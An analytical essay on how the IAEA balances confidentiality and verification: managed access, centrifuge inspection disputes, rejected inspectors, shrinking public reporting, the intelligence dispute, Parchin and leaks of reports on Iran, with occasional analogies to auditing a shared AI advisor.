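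The Secretariat had proposed only two grounds, safety and the protection of proprietary or commercially sensitive information. Belgium wanted to add physical protection, the guards, fences and alarms that stop people stealing nuclear material. Germany agreed, citing site maps that nobody was allowed to take off the premises. Australia pointed out that a state in a tense region might have unusually strict security, and that inspectors did not need to know the details.

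Germany also wanted to protect information that could help other countries build weapons. It told the committee that it had agreed with the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands in the late 1950s to keep centrifuge technology classified, and that this had been one of the most effective non-proliferation measures ever. Germany's concern was reasonable, because inspectors come from many countries, and checking that one state has no weapons programme should not help another state start one.

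Other proposals were too broad. Australia suggested national security as a ground, Mexico suggested "confidential or restricted" information, and Germany suggested "classified" information. The Netherlands objected that a state could classify whatever it liked. The United States, drawing on its experience of inspections with the former Soviet Union, supported managed access but did not want it to apply to everything. Germany offered to reconsider its proposal if the text covered security in some other way. By January 1997 Australia had turned against the phrase "national security interests" because states could interpret it differently.

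The final text lists proliferation-sensitive information, safety or physical protection requirements, and proprietary or commercially sensitive information. It does not mention classified information or national security. A state can still protect a classified centrifuge design, but only by saying that the design is sensitive for one of the listed reasons.

Within those categories, Rosenthal and colleagues conclude, the state alone decides which details are sensitive. The Agency decides which activities it needs to carry out to give "credible assurance" that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Managed access must not prevent these activities, and the article contains no exception. Brazil had wanted a weaker condition that gave inspectors only the right to resolve an inconsistency, but the committee did not accept it.

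These two powers will sometimes conflict, since a state may call a machine a trade secret when the Agency says it has to see it. On paper, the Agency should prevail, but Article 7 does not say who judges what is necessary. Greece proposed adding "it (the Agency) deems necessary", and the chairman replied that this was unnecessary because everybody already understood the article that way. Adding the words would have been safer, because a government that wants to keep an inspector out in 2026 may not feel bound by what a committee chairman said in 1997, and the inspector cannot force entry.

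Managed access covers only what inspectors see on a visit, so a state cannot use it to leave a building or other required information out of its declaration. The state may tell the Agency in advance where it expects to need managed access, but it does not have to. South Africa had complained that a compulsory list would be almost impossible to keep up to date for every building. The Secretariat replied that states had found advance notice easy in field trials, and that they only had to say where they might want restrictions, not what the restrictions would be.

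The negotiators left open how a state should protect its secrets when inspectors ask for access at short notice. Inspectors who are already at a nuclear site can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Japan understood these circumstances as something like a "hot pursuit", but the Secretariat found that too dramatic and wanted to include cases where an inspector simply saw something he did not understand. In field trials, inspectors had got into places on a site within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases. Such quick access helps verification, but a state may need longer to cover its secrets. Rosenthal and colleagues found nothing in the record to explain how the two sides should arrange managed access in so little time.

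### Two disputes over centrifuges

Gas centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. One machine enriches it only slightly, so plants pipe many together into a cascade. The machines that enrich uranium for power reactors can also enrich it for bombs if the operator connects the cascades differently or runs the product through them again. Inspectors need to know how much uranium goes in and out, how enriched it is and whether anybody has changed the pipes. They have less need to know how the centrifuges work, which is the plant's most valuable and dangerous secret.

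*The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) describes how disagreements over access to sensitive areas delayed a standard approach for centrifuge plants by more than a decade. The countries with the technology worked one out in the early 1980s with the IAEA and the inspectorate of Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. The project was called "hexapartite" because it involved six countries: Australia, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States. In an interview for a series by PNNL, an American government laboratory, one negotiator recalls trying in 1985 to find an approach that would be "palatable".

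Under the compromise, inspectors do most of their work outside the cascade halls, in the areas where operators connect and weigh the uranium cylinders. They can also enter the halls unannounced a limited number of times a year. The operator has about two hours to let them in, which is enough time to cover or put away some sensitive items but should not be enough to rebuild a cascade. Inside, inspectors can check whether the pipework still matches the design they know.

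Even a few visits can deter cheating if the operator cannot predict them. Suppose inspectors make twelve visits a year on random days, and an operator needs illegal pipework in place for 30 days. The chance that at least one visit falls within those 30 days is about 64%. With four visits a year, it is only 29%. Random visits reveal much less of the operator's secret information than having inspectors in the hall every week, but they work only if inspectors can arrive at any time.

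Brazil wanted more protection than this for its new enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. When inspectors arrived in April 2004, according to the Arms Control Association, Brazil let them monitor the uranium entering and leaving the plant but kept them from seeing many of the centrifuge components. The association reported at the time that Brazil said its machines were up to 30% more efficient than earlier ones and that competitors could steal the design if inspectors looked at them. Brazil offered tests on the uranium and the surrounding area instead.

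Brazil's secret was mainly in the bearings. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* explains that the country's design used two magnetic bearings instead of one, and that Brazil reportedly worried that two hours would not be long enough to hide them. So it wanted a permanent screen.

In October 2004, Brazil offered to show IAEA inspectors the pipes and valves while keeping other components behind panels. The head of its nuclear energy commission said that the Agency was no longer asking for "total and unrestricted access". Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004) reported that three inspectors visited on 19 October to find out whether they could still do their work under these restrictions. They evidently decided that they could, because by late November the Agency had approved a limited start. According to MercoPress' *IAEA and Brazil agree on atomic inspection*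 (2004), the plant was expected to enrich small amounts of uranium for six to eight months while the authorities made final adjustments. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) describes the Agency's acceptance as the end of the dispute.

The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* criticised the deal, pointing out that Brazil's military had run a secret bomb programme in the 1980s, which the country repudiated in 1990, and that the IAEA had a long history of protecting commercial secrets. Other critics warned that Iran would ask for the same treatment. The point about Brazil's history is strong, because a country that once hid a weapons programme should expect people to be suspicious of a screen. The point about the IAEA's record is weaker, because a screen protects Brazil even if an inspector is dishonest, whereas the Agency's promise of confidentiality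 does not.

Brazil was probably right, on technical grounds, that inspectors did not need to see the bearings. Inspectors can weigh the uranium, measure its enrichment and follow the pipes without knowing what holds the rotor in place. They tested this approach at the plant before accepting it, and the compromise applied only to the plant's first module. Hiding the pipes would have been much more worrying, because they show what the cascade can produce. The two sides negotiated the compromise under the older safeguards agreement, not as managed access under Article 7 of the Additional Protocol, which Brazil had not accepted.

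### A machine that says only yes or no

In 1996, Russia, the United States and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to work out how the Agency could check plutonium from dismantled nuclear weapons and make sure it never went back into weapons. Some of this plutonium was still in weapon parts, whose shape, mass and exact composition were secret. Ordinary measurements would have revealed some of these secrets to inspectors from countries without nuclear weapons, and the NPT forbids the nuclear-weapon states to help such countries make nuclear weapons.

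The proposed solution was an information barrier. A detector inside a shielded enclosure measures the radiation from a closed container, and a simple computer compares the result with values both sides have agreed on. The inspector sees only a green or red light for each question, such as whether the container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is of weapons quality and whether there is more than a certain amount. Nobody sees the measurement itself, and the equipment does not store it.

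The owner of the plutonium fears that such a machine may hide a transmitter or memory chip, while the inspector fears that it may show green whatever is in the container. The owner therefore wants to inspect every part and keep control of the machine, and the inspector wants to be sure that nobody has altered it since he last tested it. The inspector can test it on plutonium whose properties are not secret. He can also pick at random from several identical machines, using one for the measurement and taking another apart. But it is difficult to give both sides enough confidence in the same machine at the same time.

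The initiative produced prototype equipment, demonstrations and a model agreement before the three parties ended it in 2002. Neither Russia nor the United States placed secret weapon parts under IAEA verification through it. The safeguards textbook *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019) lists the initiative under "Beyond Safeguards", along with a proposed treaty to end the production of material for weapons. The technology looked promising, but no inspectorate has had to rely on it for years in a plant whose owner might want to cheat.

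An information barrier for an AI log would be a program that read each conversation and reported to the auditors only whether the conversation had broken a rule. This would be easy for a rule such as "no more than 100 questions a day" but much harder for "no help with evading an embargo", which would require a judgement that the auditors could not check without reading the conversation.

### Refusing an inspector

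A state also has some control over who inspects it. The Director General has to send it the name, nationality, qualifications and grade of each proposed inspector. Under the model comprehensive agreement, the state has 30 days to say whether it accepts. The Additional Protocol makes it harder to block an inspector by not replying, because inspectors count as accepted unless the state rejects them within three months of being told of the Board's approval.

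The state can also object to an inspector who has already worked there for years, and the model agreement does not require it to give a reason. The Agency must then propose somebody else. If a state's repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board.

A government may need to reject an inspector it suspects of working for a foreign intelligence service, because it may be unable to prove the suspicion without revealing its own sources. Inspectors are immune from arrest during a mission, so keeping the person out is the most practical protection the government has. The same power would reassure members of a shared AI advisor, who would probably not want a rival's former intelligence officer reading their questions.

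Iran used its power to reject inspectors against the inspectorate in September 2023. It withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors shortly after the United States, Britain, France and Germany had criticised Iran at the Board. Grossi said Iran had removed about a third of the Agency's core group of its most experienced inspectors for the country. He condemned the decision as disproportionate and unprecedented, but acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally allowed it. Iran said it was exercising its rights.

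The Agency could send other inspectors, but it could not easily replace the knowledge of those Iran had removed. Someone who has visited an enrichment plant for years may notice a new pipe or an odd explanation that a newcomer would miss. The model agreement addresses repeated refusals that impede inspections, but it does not limit how many accepted inspectors a state may remove at once. With a limit on removals made without a stated reason, Iran could still have excluded an individual it distrusted, but not a third of the experienced team.

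## What do other states and the public receive, and can they check the inspectors?

A government can screen the inspectors who come to its own plants, but it also relies on inspectors in other countries, and it will never read those inspectors' files. States send the Agency around 700,000 entries from their nuclear accounts each year, according to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), a paper for the Board. The public gets little more than a sentence about a state in good standing.

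### Reports on a single country

In November 2025, the Board asked Grossi to report on Iran before each quarterly meeting and include the location, quantity, chemical form and enrichment of its uranium. The IAEA's June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), puts Iran's enriched uranium at 9,874.9 kg on 13 June 2025, the day Israel's attacks began. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched up to 60%, close to weapons grade.

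According to a footnote, inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg. The other 8 kg is based on Iran's own information and the Agency's estimates. Readers can therefore tell roughly how far to trust the figure without seeing the inspectors' files. The Agency has no figure for the period after the attacks because it does not know how much enriched uranium Iran still has or where it is.

The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group, complained that the report contained much less about the uranium's location than Grossi had told journalists. The Institute also found nothing in the report about other sites where the material might be buried, such as the tunnels at Fordow. If the Institute is right, newspaper readers learned more about the uranium's location from the Director General's interviews than governments did from his restricted report.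 He may have had good reasons for leaving his opinions out of a formal document, but confidentiality was probably not one of them, since he shared those opinions with the press.

### The yearly report on every state

The Secretariat's yearly Safeguards Implementation Report goes to all the Agency's members and also describes problems that are not serious enough for a separate country report. The Board takes note of the report in June and then authorises publication of the Safeguards Statement, with some background and a summary.

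A leak of the full report for 2012 let outsiders see what the public version leaves out. Goldschmidt, a former head of the Agency's safeguards department, reviewed its section on difficulties in *Serious Deficiencies Exposed by Latest IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report* (2013). The Secretariat had named states whose accounting reports arrived more than 40 days late. Brazil had sent over 180 late reports (18% of its total), Thailand 16 (81%), and Syria two (100%).

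The Secretariat did not name the "several" states that had delayed inspectors at a plant, limited what they could do there, restricted environmental sampling or refused access. For 71 states, the Agency could not get timely answers to its questions. Goldschmidt considered refusals of access and sampling the most important signs that a state might be hiding something, and pointed out that inspectors had met such refusals in North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria before the Agency found those countries in non-compliance.

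He wanted the Secretariat to name any state that had deliberately delayed access or sampling without good reason. That would tell other governments far more than a list of late reports. But the Secretariat would also have to judge a state's motives in front of those governments, which is probably why it preferred to count late reports.

### What the public conclusions claim

The conclusions in the Safeguards Statement have standard forms, which depend on the state's agreement and on how far the Agency has got in evaluating the state.

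| Agreement | Conclusion | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | "All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" | Material hidden so well that the Agency found no sign of it |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | "Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" | Whether the state has undeclared material |
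| Comprehensive agreement only | Declared material remained in peaceful activities | Whether the state has undeclared material |
| Item-specific agreement | The material, plants and other items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities | Everything else in the country |
| Voluntary agreement of a nuclear-weapon state | Material under safeguards at selected plants remained in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it as the agreement allows | Everything else in the country, including the weapons programme |

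The Agency calls the first of these the broader conclusion. In Ukraine, for example, Russia's invasion has kept inspectors from verifying some declared material. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the Agency could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine in 2025, although it found nothing that suggested a weapons programme. Ukraine received the second, narrower conclusion instead, which is not an accusation against it.

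Iran's result for 2025 does not fit any of the standard forms. The Agency drew no conclusion about material that Iran had previously declared at several plants, including a stockpile of highly enriched uranium that the Agency could not find.

Before stating each standard conclusion, the Secretariat reports that it "found no indication" of diversion or, for the broader conclusion, of undeclared material or activities either. This finding is reassuring only if inspectors did enough work to detect a problem, because inspectors who did little would also find no indication of one. Under its own rule, the Agency must first complete all the necessary activities and follow up every anomaly. It acknowledges that it can offer credible but not absolute assurance.

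The Secretariat has several internal checks on whether the work was sufficient. The staff group for each state writes an evaluation report, which a director must approve. An internal committee then reviews the report and recommends a conclusion to the Director General, while a separate section of the safeguards department checks the report's quality. Other governments see none of these papers, though they used to have another way to judge the inspectors' work.

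### The figures that disappeared

Heinonen (2017), in *A return to transparent safeguards reporting*, compared the Safeguards Implementation Reports for 2000, 2010 and 2015. Like Goldschmidt, he is a former head of the safeguards department.

In 2000, the Secretariat told member states how often inspectors had met two goals. The quantity goal was to do enough work at a plant to conclude that nobody had diverted a significant quantity of material over the accounting period, usually a year. Inspectors met this goal fully if they satisfied every item on a standard list, and partially if they covered at least the most likely ways of diverting material. The timeliness goal was to visit often enough to catch a sudden diversion soon after it happened.

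Direct-use material, which a state can make into bomb parts without further enrichment or irradiation in a reactor, was held at 276 plants. Inspectors fully met the quantity goal at 88% of these plants, partially met it at 7%, and did not meet it at the remaining 14 or so. They fully met it at 93% of the 58 plants whose direct-use material had not been in a reactor and was therefore easiest to turn into a weapon. Across all direct-use material, they fully met the timeliness goal in 85% of cases.

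A missed inspection goal was not evidence of diversion, since a broken camera could be the cause. The Secretariat examined the reasons for each failure and described them to member states without naming the plant or country. This let member states see how thorough inspections were overall while protecting each country's secrets.

The later reports contained less and less of this, as the results for enrichment plants show.

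| Year | What the yearly report contained | Enrichment plants |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Separate results for quantity and timeliness, with reasons for failures | Quantity goal fully met at 6 of 9 plants, timeliness goal at 8 of 9 |
| 2010 | One combined result for each type of plant and group of states | In states without an Additional Protocol, objectives met at 6 of the 8 plants evaluated |
| 2015 | Numbers of inspections and days worked, but no results against goals | In states without an Additional Protocol, 249 inspections at 11 plants |

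Between 2010 and 2015, inspections at enrichment plants in states without an Additional Protocol rose from 73 to 249, and the days inspectors spent there almost quadrupled. Iran was in this group and probably accounts for most of the increase. A government reading the 2015 report could see that inspectors had worked much harder, but not whether they had done enough.

Heinonen attributes part of the change to a new way of planning inspections. Under the older system, from the 1980s, the Agency had one list of checks for each type of plant. The lists aimed at a 90%, 50% or 20% chance of detecting a diversion, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. The Agency later began writing a separate plan for each state, with fewer routine inspections in countries that had earned the broader conclusion. The Secretariat said in its 2014 paper that it would judge performance by whether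 inspectors had carried out the yearly plan for each state and whether the plan had met its objectives.

This is a fair reason to change the table, because a success rate means less when every state has a different plan, but it does not justify leaving the results out. The IAEA wrote in the same paper that it would still express its goals at declared plants as chances of detection, and that performance results "will continue to be reported" in the yearly report. Heinonen found no results in the report for the following year, although the Agency's guidelines still set minimum goals for plants and states.

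Confidentiality is not a convincing excuse either, because the Secretariat could have avoided identifying countries by giving worldwide totals, as it did in 2000. The 2010 tables instead divided plants into groups so small that one contained a single enrichment plant, and an expert could work out which country some rows referred to.

The European Union's statement and *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), by the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, show that the report for 2025 covered Iran, Ukraine, nuclear-powered ships, the safeguards department's use of AI and the proportion of women on its staff. Neither delegation mentioned results against inspection goals. This is only weak evidence that the report still omits them, because a short diplomatic speech could easily leave out such figures.

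Auditors of a shared AI advisor could publish the equivalent of the 2000 figures with almost no loss of secrecy. For example, they could state what share of conversations they read that year without revealing what anyone asked.

### Iraq's declared material was not the problem

Better figures on inspections would not have exposed what Iraq was hiding. Before 1991, the Agency's conclusions covered only declared material, and Iraq's declared material had raised no alarm. Outsiders who took this to mean Iraq was keeping its promises learned after the Gulf War that it had hidden what *Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) calls a "massive nuclear weapons program".

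The inspectors' files on declared plants did not describe the hidden programme, so publishing them would have helped only if a reader knew of a site they left out. A complete log of an AI advisor's answers would have the same weakness if a member could question a second, unrecorded copy.

The Agency responded by looking for information beyond what each state reported about itself. In 1991, it set up a unit to analyse open sources and told the Board that it would also use information that member states had collected through "national means", a euphemism for intelligence. It wrote its first evaluation of a state as a whole in 1995. In 2000, it told the Board that it had to evaluate all available information before it could conclude that a state had nothing undeclared.

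This made another Iraq less likely. It also meant that conclusions might depend on evidence that the accused state's friends could not examine.

### The dispute over intelligence

From 2004, the Secretariat used the term "State-level concept" for the idea of tailoring safeguards to a state's nuclear activities as a whole. By 2014, it had fully tailored plans for 53 states. According to Hibbs, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, the Secretariat's technical experts had spent years redesigning the system and inventing labels for it without explaining much to member states. In September 2012, the General Conference asked for an explanation.

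Russia was the most important critic of the new approach, which its diplomats called "intelligence-driven" and the Agency preferred to call "information-driven". Russian diplomats had objected in late 2011 when Director General Yukiya Amano, relying partly on intelligence from member states, suggested that Iran had worked on nuclear weapons. Russia worried that bad intelligence could give the United States and its allies a pretext to interfere in countries where Russia had interests. It was also unhappy with how the Agency had handled information that a former Soviet weapons scientist had worked in Iran. It wanted member states to approve the new approach formally.

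Iran took up part of the argument and claimed to speak for over a hundred non-aligned countries. Its ambassador told the Board that Western countries wanted to use safeguards to enter the "national security domain" of developing states. He was defending a government under investigation, but the problem of evidence was real. Hibbs points out that a country may protect its source by blurring or otherwise degrading a photograph before giving it to the Agency, which makes it harder to authenticate. Somebody had also just leaked a document on Iran to the press, apparently for political effect.

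After the Director General's first report, in August 2013, several states asked for more detail. The Secretariat held six technical meetings with member states between January and July 2014 and issued its second paper, GOV/2014/41, that August. In it, the Secretariat promised that the concept would give the Agency no new rights and states no new obligations. Nuclear accounting would remain the core of the work. Staff would plan inspections using a closed list of six factors about each state, such as its nuclear industry and its record of cooperation. They would analyse how a state could obtain material for a weapon without judging whether it intended to.

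On intelligence, the Secretariat replied that information from third parties was "a very small part" of what it had. Staff checked the credibility of each item and compared it with everything else. Some items had proved accurate and others had not. If an item raised a question, the Agency always approached the state concerned first, which resolved most questions. The Secretariat said it would also keep the Board informed about how it used such information.

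Most of this is sensible, and approaching the accused state first is an important protection. But the argument about quantity is weak, because a single photograph of a secret enrichment plant would matter more than 700,000 accounting entries. Russia therefore can't take comfort from the Agency having few such photographs. The Secretariat described its procedure carefully but could not let Russia check whether staff had followed it in a particular case.

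Tailoring also made it hard for states to check whether they are treated equally. In 2014, the 53 states with tailored plans held 75% of all material under safeguards and took up about half of the safeguards budget. The 55 states with only a comprehensive agreement held 2% of the material and took up more than 20% of the budget. The difference has a good technical reason, because the Agency has fewer ways to look for undeclared activities in the second group. But each plan is internal, and the Agency discusses the relevant parts only with the state or regional authority concerned. A government that suspects it is inspected more than its neighbour for political reasons therefore cannot compare the two plans.

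The Secretariat asked the Board only to "take note" of its paper. Russia had wanted governments to decide.

### Parchin

American politicians encountered the same confidentiality in 2015. On 14 July, the day Iran concluded its nuclear deal with six powers, it also agreed with the IAEA on a plan to resolve questions about its past weapons work. The plan had two separate, confidential arrangements, one of them on inspections at Parchin, a military complex where Iran may have carried out weapons-related tests.

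While Congress was reviewing the nuclear deal, Senator Tom Cotton and Congressman Mike Pompeo visited Vienna, where, according to Cotton's office, the Agency told them that it would not share the arrangements with other nations, Congress or the public. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2015) published a letter from its chairman, Ed Royce, who argued that Iran would treat Parchin as a precedent for inspections of other suspicious sites. He conceded that sharing such arrangements might not be normal practice but thought Iran's case was unusual.

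Senator Bob Menendez, a Democrat, shared the Republicans' complaint. The Hill's *GOP raises pressure over Iran 'side deals'* quotes him as believing that the law on reviewing the deal "really meant for everything to be available". The White House offered lawmakers classified briefings instead. According to HuffPost, Wendy Sherman, an American negotiator, told senators that such confidentiality was standard and that the Agency also had secret arrangements with the United States.

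Amano met US senators on 5 August and told them that he had a legal duty to protect safeguards confidentiality (*IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano’s Statement to Media After Meeting U.S. Senators*, 2015). Senator Bob Corker, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, said the meeting had left him "far less assured" (RFE/RL, *Iran Nuclear Watchdog's Visit Doesn't Reassure U.S. Senators*, 2015).

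Two weeks later, the Associated Press reported on a draft under which Iranians would carry out the inspection at Parchin. In *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano*, Amano rejected the suggestion that he had handed inspections over to Iran. He repeated that he had to keep the arrangement confidential, as he did "hundreds of such arrangements" with other states. He could say only that it was "technically sound" and did not lower the Agency's standards. In September, Cotton and Pompeo wrote to him again, after reports that Iran had submitted a sample it had collected itself at Parchin.

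Amano was right that he had a duty to keep the document confidential. If he had shown it to Congress, he would have had to explain to every other state why its own confidential arrangements were safer. But his reply left the main question open, because samples collected by a state under suspicion are useful only if inspectors control where and how it collects them. The Agency could have published a general standard for such cases, including what inspectors must watch and who keeps the equipment, so that lawmakers at least knew what "technically sound" meant. Doing so would not have revealed anything about Parchin.

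### Who decides whether a report becomes public?

Iran thinks the IAEA publishes too much. It cites paragraph 5 of the model agreement, which requires the state's consent before the IAEA publishes even summarised information. In a 2021 letter that the IAEA circulated, Iran made two objections to the release of the Director General's reports on Iran.

Iran's first objection was that the reports are not summaries. A supplementary part of its agreement lets the Agency publish a list of facilities and the amounts of material in "effective kilograms", a unit that counts highly enriched uranium for more than low-enriched uranium. But the reports gave some quantities to the gram and described how Iran had built and operated its plants. Iran's second objection was that a decision by the Board is not enough without Iran's consent. Iran also wanted only Board members to receive the reports. It counted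 more than 1,000 users, from all the member states, who had access to the website where the Agency posts them.

The Board continues to release the reports. The June 2026 report is dated 4 June, and according to its cover, the Board lifted the restriction on 10 June. *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (Liechtenstein, 2026), an Associated Press article, had already quoted the report on the day it went to member states.

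Iran has a strong case on the wording alone, because paragraph 5 has no exception that allows publication without consent. The practical case against Iran's reading is also strong. Under that reading, a state that had lost track of or was hiding 440 kg of highly enriched uranium could prevent the public from learning this officially. The model agreement would be clearer if it let the Board publish its reasons whenever it found a state in non-compliance, even without that state's consent.

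### What an outsider can check

Anyone can compare the Safeguards Statement from one year to the next and ask why the Agency's conclusion about a state has changed. They can also check whether the Agency withholds a conclusion when it loses access, as it did for part of Iran's material. If the Agency had vouched for that uranium in 2025, the public could have seen that it lacked the access to support its conclusion.

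Newspapers and research institutes can buy commercial satellite images similar to those the Agency uses. The Agency used such images to spot regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. Governments also have information of their own. A government that has exported uranium knows how much it sent, and one with good intelligence may know of a building that the Agency has never mentioned.

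Outsiders cannot find out whether a seal was intact, what a sample contained or whether the staff group for a state overlooked a discrepancy. They also cannot distinguish a thorough investigation that found nothing from a poor one. The Agency's outside auditors review information security and internal procedures, so a government cannot use their approval to judge whether the conclusion about its neighbour is correct.

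The inspected state is better placed to check the inspectors, because it knows what it has done and the Agency sends it statements on the results of inspections. It will protest if the Agency wrongly accuses it, but it has strong reason to keep quiet if the Agency wrongly clears it, which is the mistake that matters most to everyone else.

Outsiders have occasionally been able to test the Agency's judgement after a war. Iraq's defeat in 1991 exposed the programme that inspectors had missed. In 2003, Director General Mohamed ElBaradei concluded that intelligence about a revived Iraqi programme was not genuine, and American-led search teams later found that he was right. Most safeguards conclusions are never tested this way.

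## How has confidential safeguards information got out?

Newspapers regularly print parts of safeguards reports that the Board has not released, most likely because a government that received the reports passed them on. Governments that give the Agency intelligence have also leaked, and the Agency says Iran obtained some of the Agency's internal papers. Iran blames the leaks on the Agency and its former staff. Nearly all the known cases concern Iran, whose file journalists and rival governments most want to read, so they are weak evidence of how well the Agency protects information about other countries, such as Japan or Brazil.

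### Governments that receive the reports

On 12 September 2005, Iran objected to leaks in a note known as INFCIRC/657. The IAEA's *Communication dated 12 September 2005 from the Permanent Mission* (2005) attached Iran's answer to the Director General's latest report. Iran quoted the note in its 2021 letter on confidentiality, which the IAEA also circulated. Iran complained that the Western media had "always" published reports meant for the Board before the Board met.

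On 2 December 2020, Iran told the Agency it planned to install three more cascades of advanced centrifuges in its underground plant at Natanz. Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, reported in *Iran urges IAEA to ensure confidentiality of safeguards info* (2020) that Reuters had the Agency's confidential report on the plan by 4 December. The leak was politically awkward for Iran because its nuclear deal with the major powers allowed only its oldest type of centrifuge in that plant.

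Iran's ambassador, Kazem Gharibabadi, announced legal action. He complained that the reports were too detailed and that the Agency's way of distributing them was flawed (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*). He also claimed that Iran had been objecting for more than two decades, but the oldest complaint he cited in his letter two months later was 15 years old.

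Since then, journalists have often obtained a report on the day the Agency sent it out. Reuters obtained the report of 31 May 2025 that day, according to Iran International's *IAEA says Iran ran undeclared nuclear program using unreported material* (2025). The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2026/8)* (2026) is dated 27 February, and Cyprus Mail's *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* (2026) appeared the same day.

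Confidential safeguards information got out again on Friday, 13 November 2026. The Agency circulated its report on Iran to member states, and the Associated Press saw a copy, according to the AP's story on Boston 25 News. The story reported that the Agency did not know exactly where Iran's newest enrichment plant was. Several media outlets had the report that day, according to the Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

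The leaked report also described letters between Iran and the Agency about confidentiality. Shortly after the US military offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, Iran wrote to the Agency that nobody must disclose, misuse or exploit such information. The Agency promised on the Thursday to protect everything confidential, and journalists were reading about that promise by the next day. Gharibabadi had said in 2020 that all of Iran's correspondence with the Agency was confidential, so by Iran's standard the leak also disclosed confidential letters.

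Two days later, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman called the premature leaks a "structural and intentional flaw" in how the Agency is run. *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports his statement but gives no evidence that anyone at the Agency intended the leaks.

The structural part of his complaint is easier to support. The Agency posts reports for member states on a website, GovAtom. Iran said the site had more than 1,000 users, including diplomats who had left their countries' missions in Vienna but still had active accounts. Nobody else seems to have published a count, but Iran's is plausible. The Agency then had a little over 170 members, so it works out at about six accounts for each. Any user could download a report and send it to colleagues at home, who could forward it again.

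Anyone can confirm that the reports got out by comparing the press quotations with the text once the Board releases it. The evidence about who leaked them is poor, because news agencies do not name their sources and an Agency employee could have sent a copy as easily as a diplomat. But so many governments hold the same file that a journalist has little need to get it from an employee.

Headlines usually call these reports "confidential", a stronger word than the Agency uses. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (September 2025) is marked "For official use only" and is now on the Agency's website. The Board lifted the restriction on the June 2026 report six days after its date, so a leak of this kind mostly makes a report public about a week early.

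That week still matters to the accused state. Iran's written reply to the report of 31 May 2025 is dated 3 June, so the accusations had been in the press for three days before other governments could read the reply. Some leaks also reveal material the Agency never publishes, such as the full yearly report for 2012 and the draft arrangement for Parchin.

Iran has itself used restricted information. Its reply of 3 June 2025, in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), quotes figures from the yearly report for 2024, although the Board's June meeting only began on 9 June. The figures show that inspectors carried out 682 inspections in the 32 states without an Additional Protocol in force, 493 of them in Iran. Iran was free to reveal its own number, but the total also covers 31 other states. The information is harmless, but by the strict reading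 that Iran applies to reports about itself, Iran should have asked those states first.

An auditor-only log would have no such mailing list, but anything the auditors wrote for the member states would probably reach the press just as quickly.

### Governments that supply intelligence

In late November 2012, the Associated Press published an apparently Iranian graph with calculations of the explosive power of a nuclear weapon. The AP said that officials of a country critical of Iran's nuclear programme had leaked it to support their argument for stopping Iran before it had a bomb. Hibbs reports speculation in Vienna that the leakers were disgruntled Israeli or Western officials who wanted to prevent negotiations with Iran.

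The source's own description makes it unusually clear how the information got out, but not which country was involved. The graph itself was much weaker evidence. Hibbs thought it added nothing to the case against Iran because outsiders knew too little about it.

Amano, then the Director General, would neither confirm nor deny that the Agency knew of the document. After talking to people who might know, Hibbs concluded that the Agency had probably seen and evaluated it before the leak, and that its staff had discussed whether it was genuine. If so, newspaper readers saw the graph without being told about the doubts of people who had studied it. The leakers could speak freely, but the Agency could not explain those doubts without revealing what information it held.

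No safeguards rule prevents a government from publishing its own intelligence after giving it to the Agency. Paragraph 5 of the safeguards agreement restricts disclosure by the Agency, not by those who give it information. Hibbs still considered the leak dangerous for the Agency, because governments will cooperate with its use of outside information only if they trust it to handle that information properly. The accused state may also find it convenient to blame the Agency for a third government's disclosure.

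A member of a shared AI advisor could cause the same trouble by publishing a shocking answer that it claimed to have received. Auditors bound to silence could not tell the public whether the answer was in the log. The members would need to agree beforehand that the auditors may confirm or deny the wording of anything a member itself publishes.

### Internal papers in Iranian hands

Leaks to the press become known, but a state that secretly reads its inspectors' files has good reason to hide it.

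Norman and Rasmussen (*Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes*, *The Wall Street Journal*, 2022) reported that Iranian military and nuclear officials had obtained confidential Agency reports between 2004 and 2006. The officials said they got the reports through "intelligence methods". They wrote notes on them and discussed how to respond to the Agency's investigations. Their methods included falsifying company records and cleaning up sites before inspectors arrived.

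As a member state, Iran already received the Director General's reports to the Board, so it would have needed intelligence methods only to get papers the Secretariat kept internal.

The *Journal*'s documents also covered Gchine, a uranium mine and mill. *Gchine Coverup Part 3*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, says the documents show that senior defence ministry officials helped organise a deception about the site, and that inventing a good cover story was not simple for Iran. The inspectors' own papers would greatly help officials in that position, who could see which of their explanations the inspectors already doubted.

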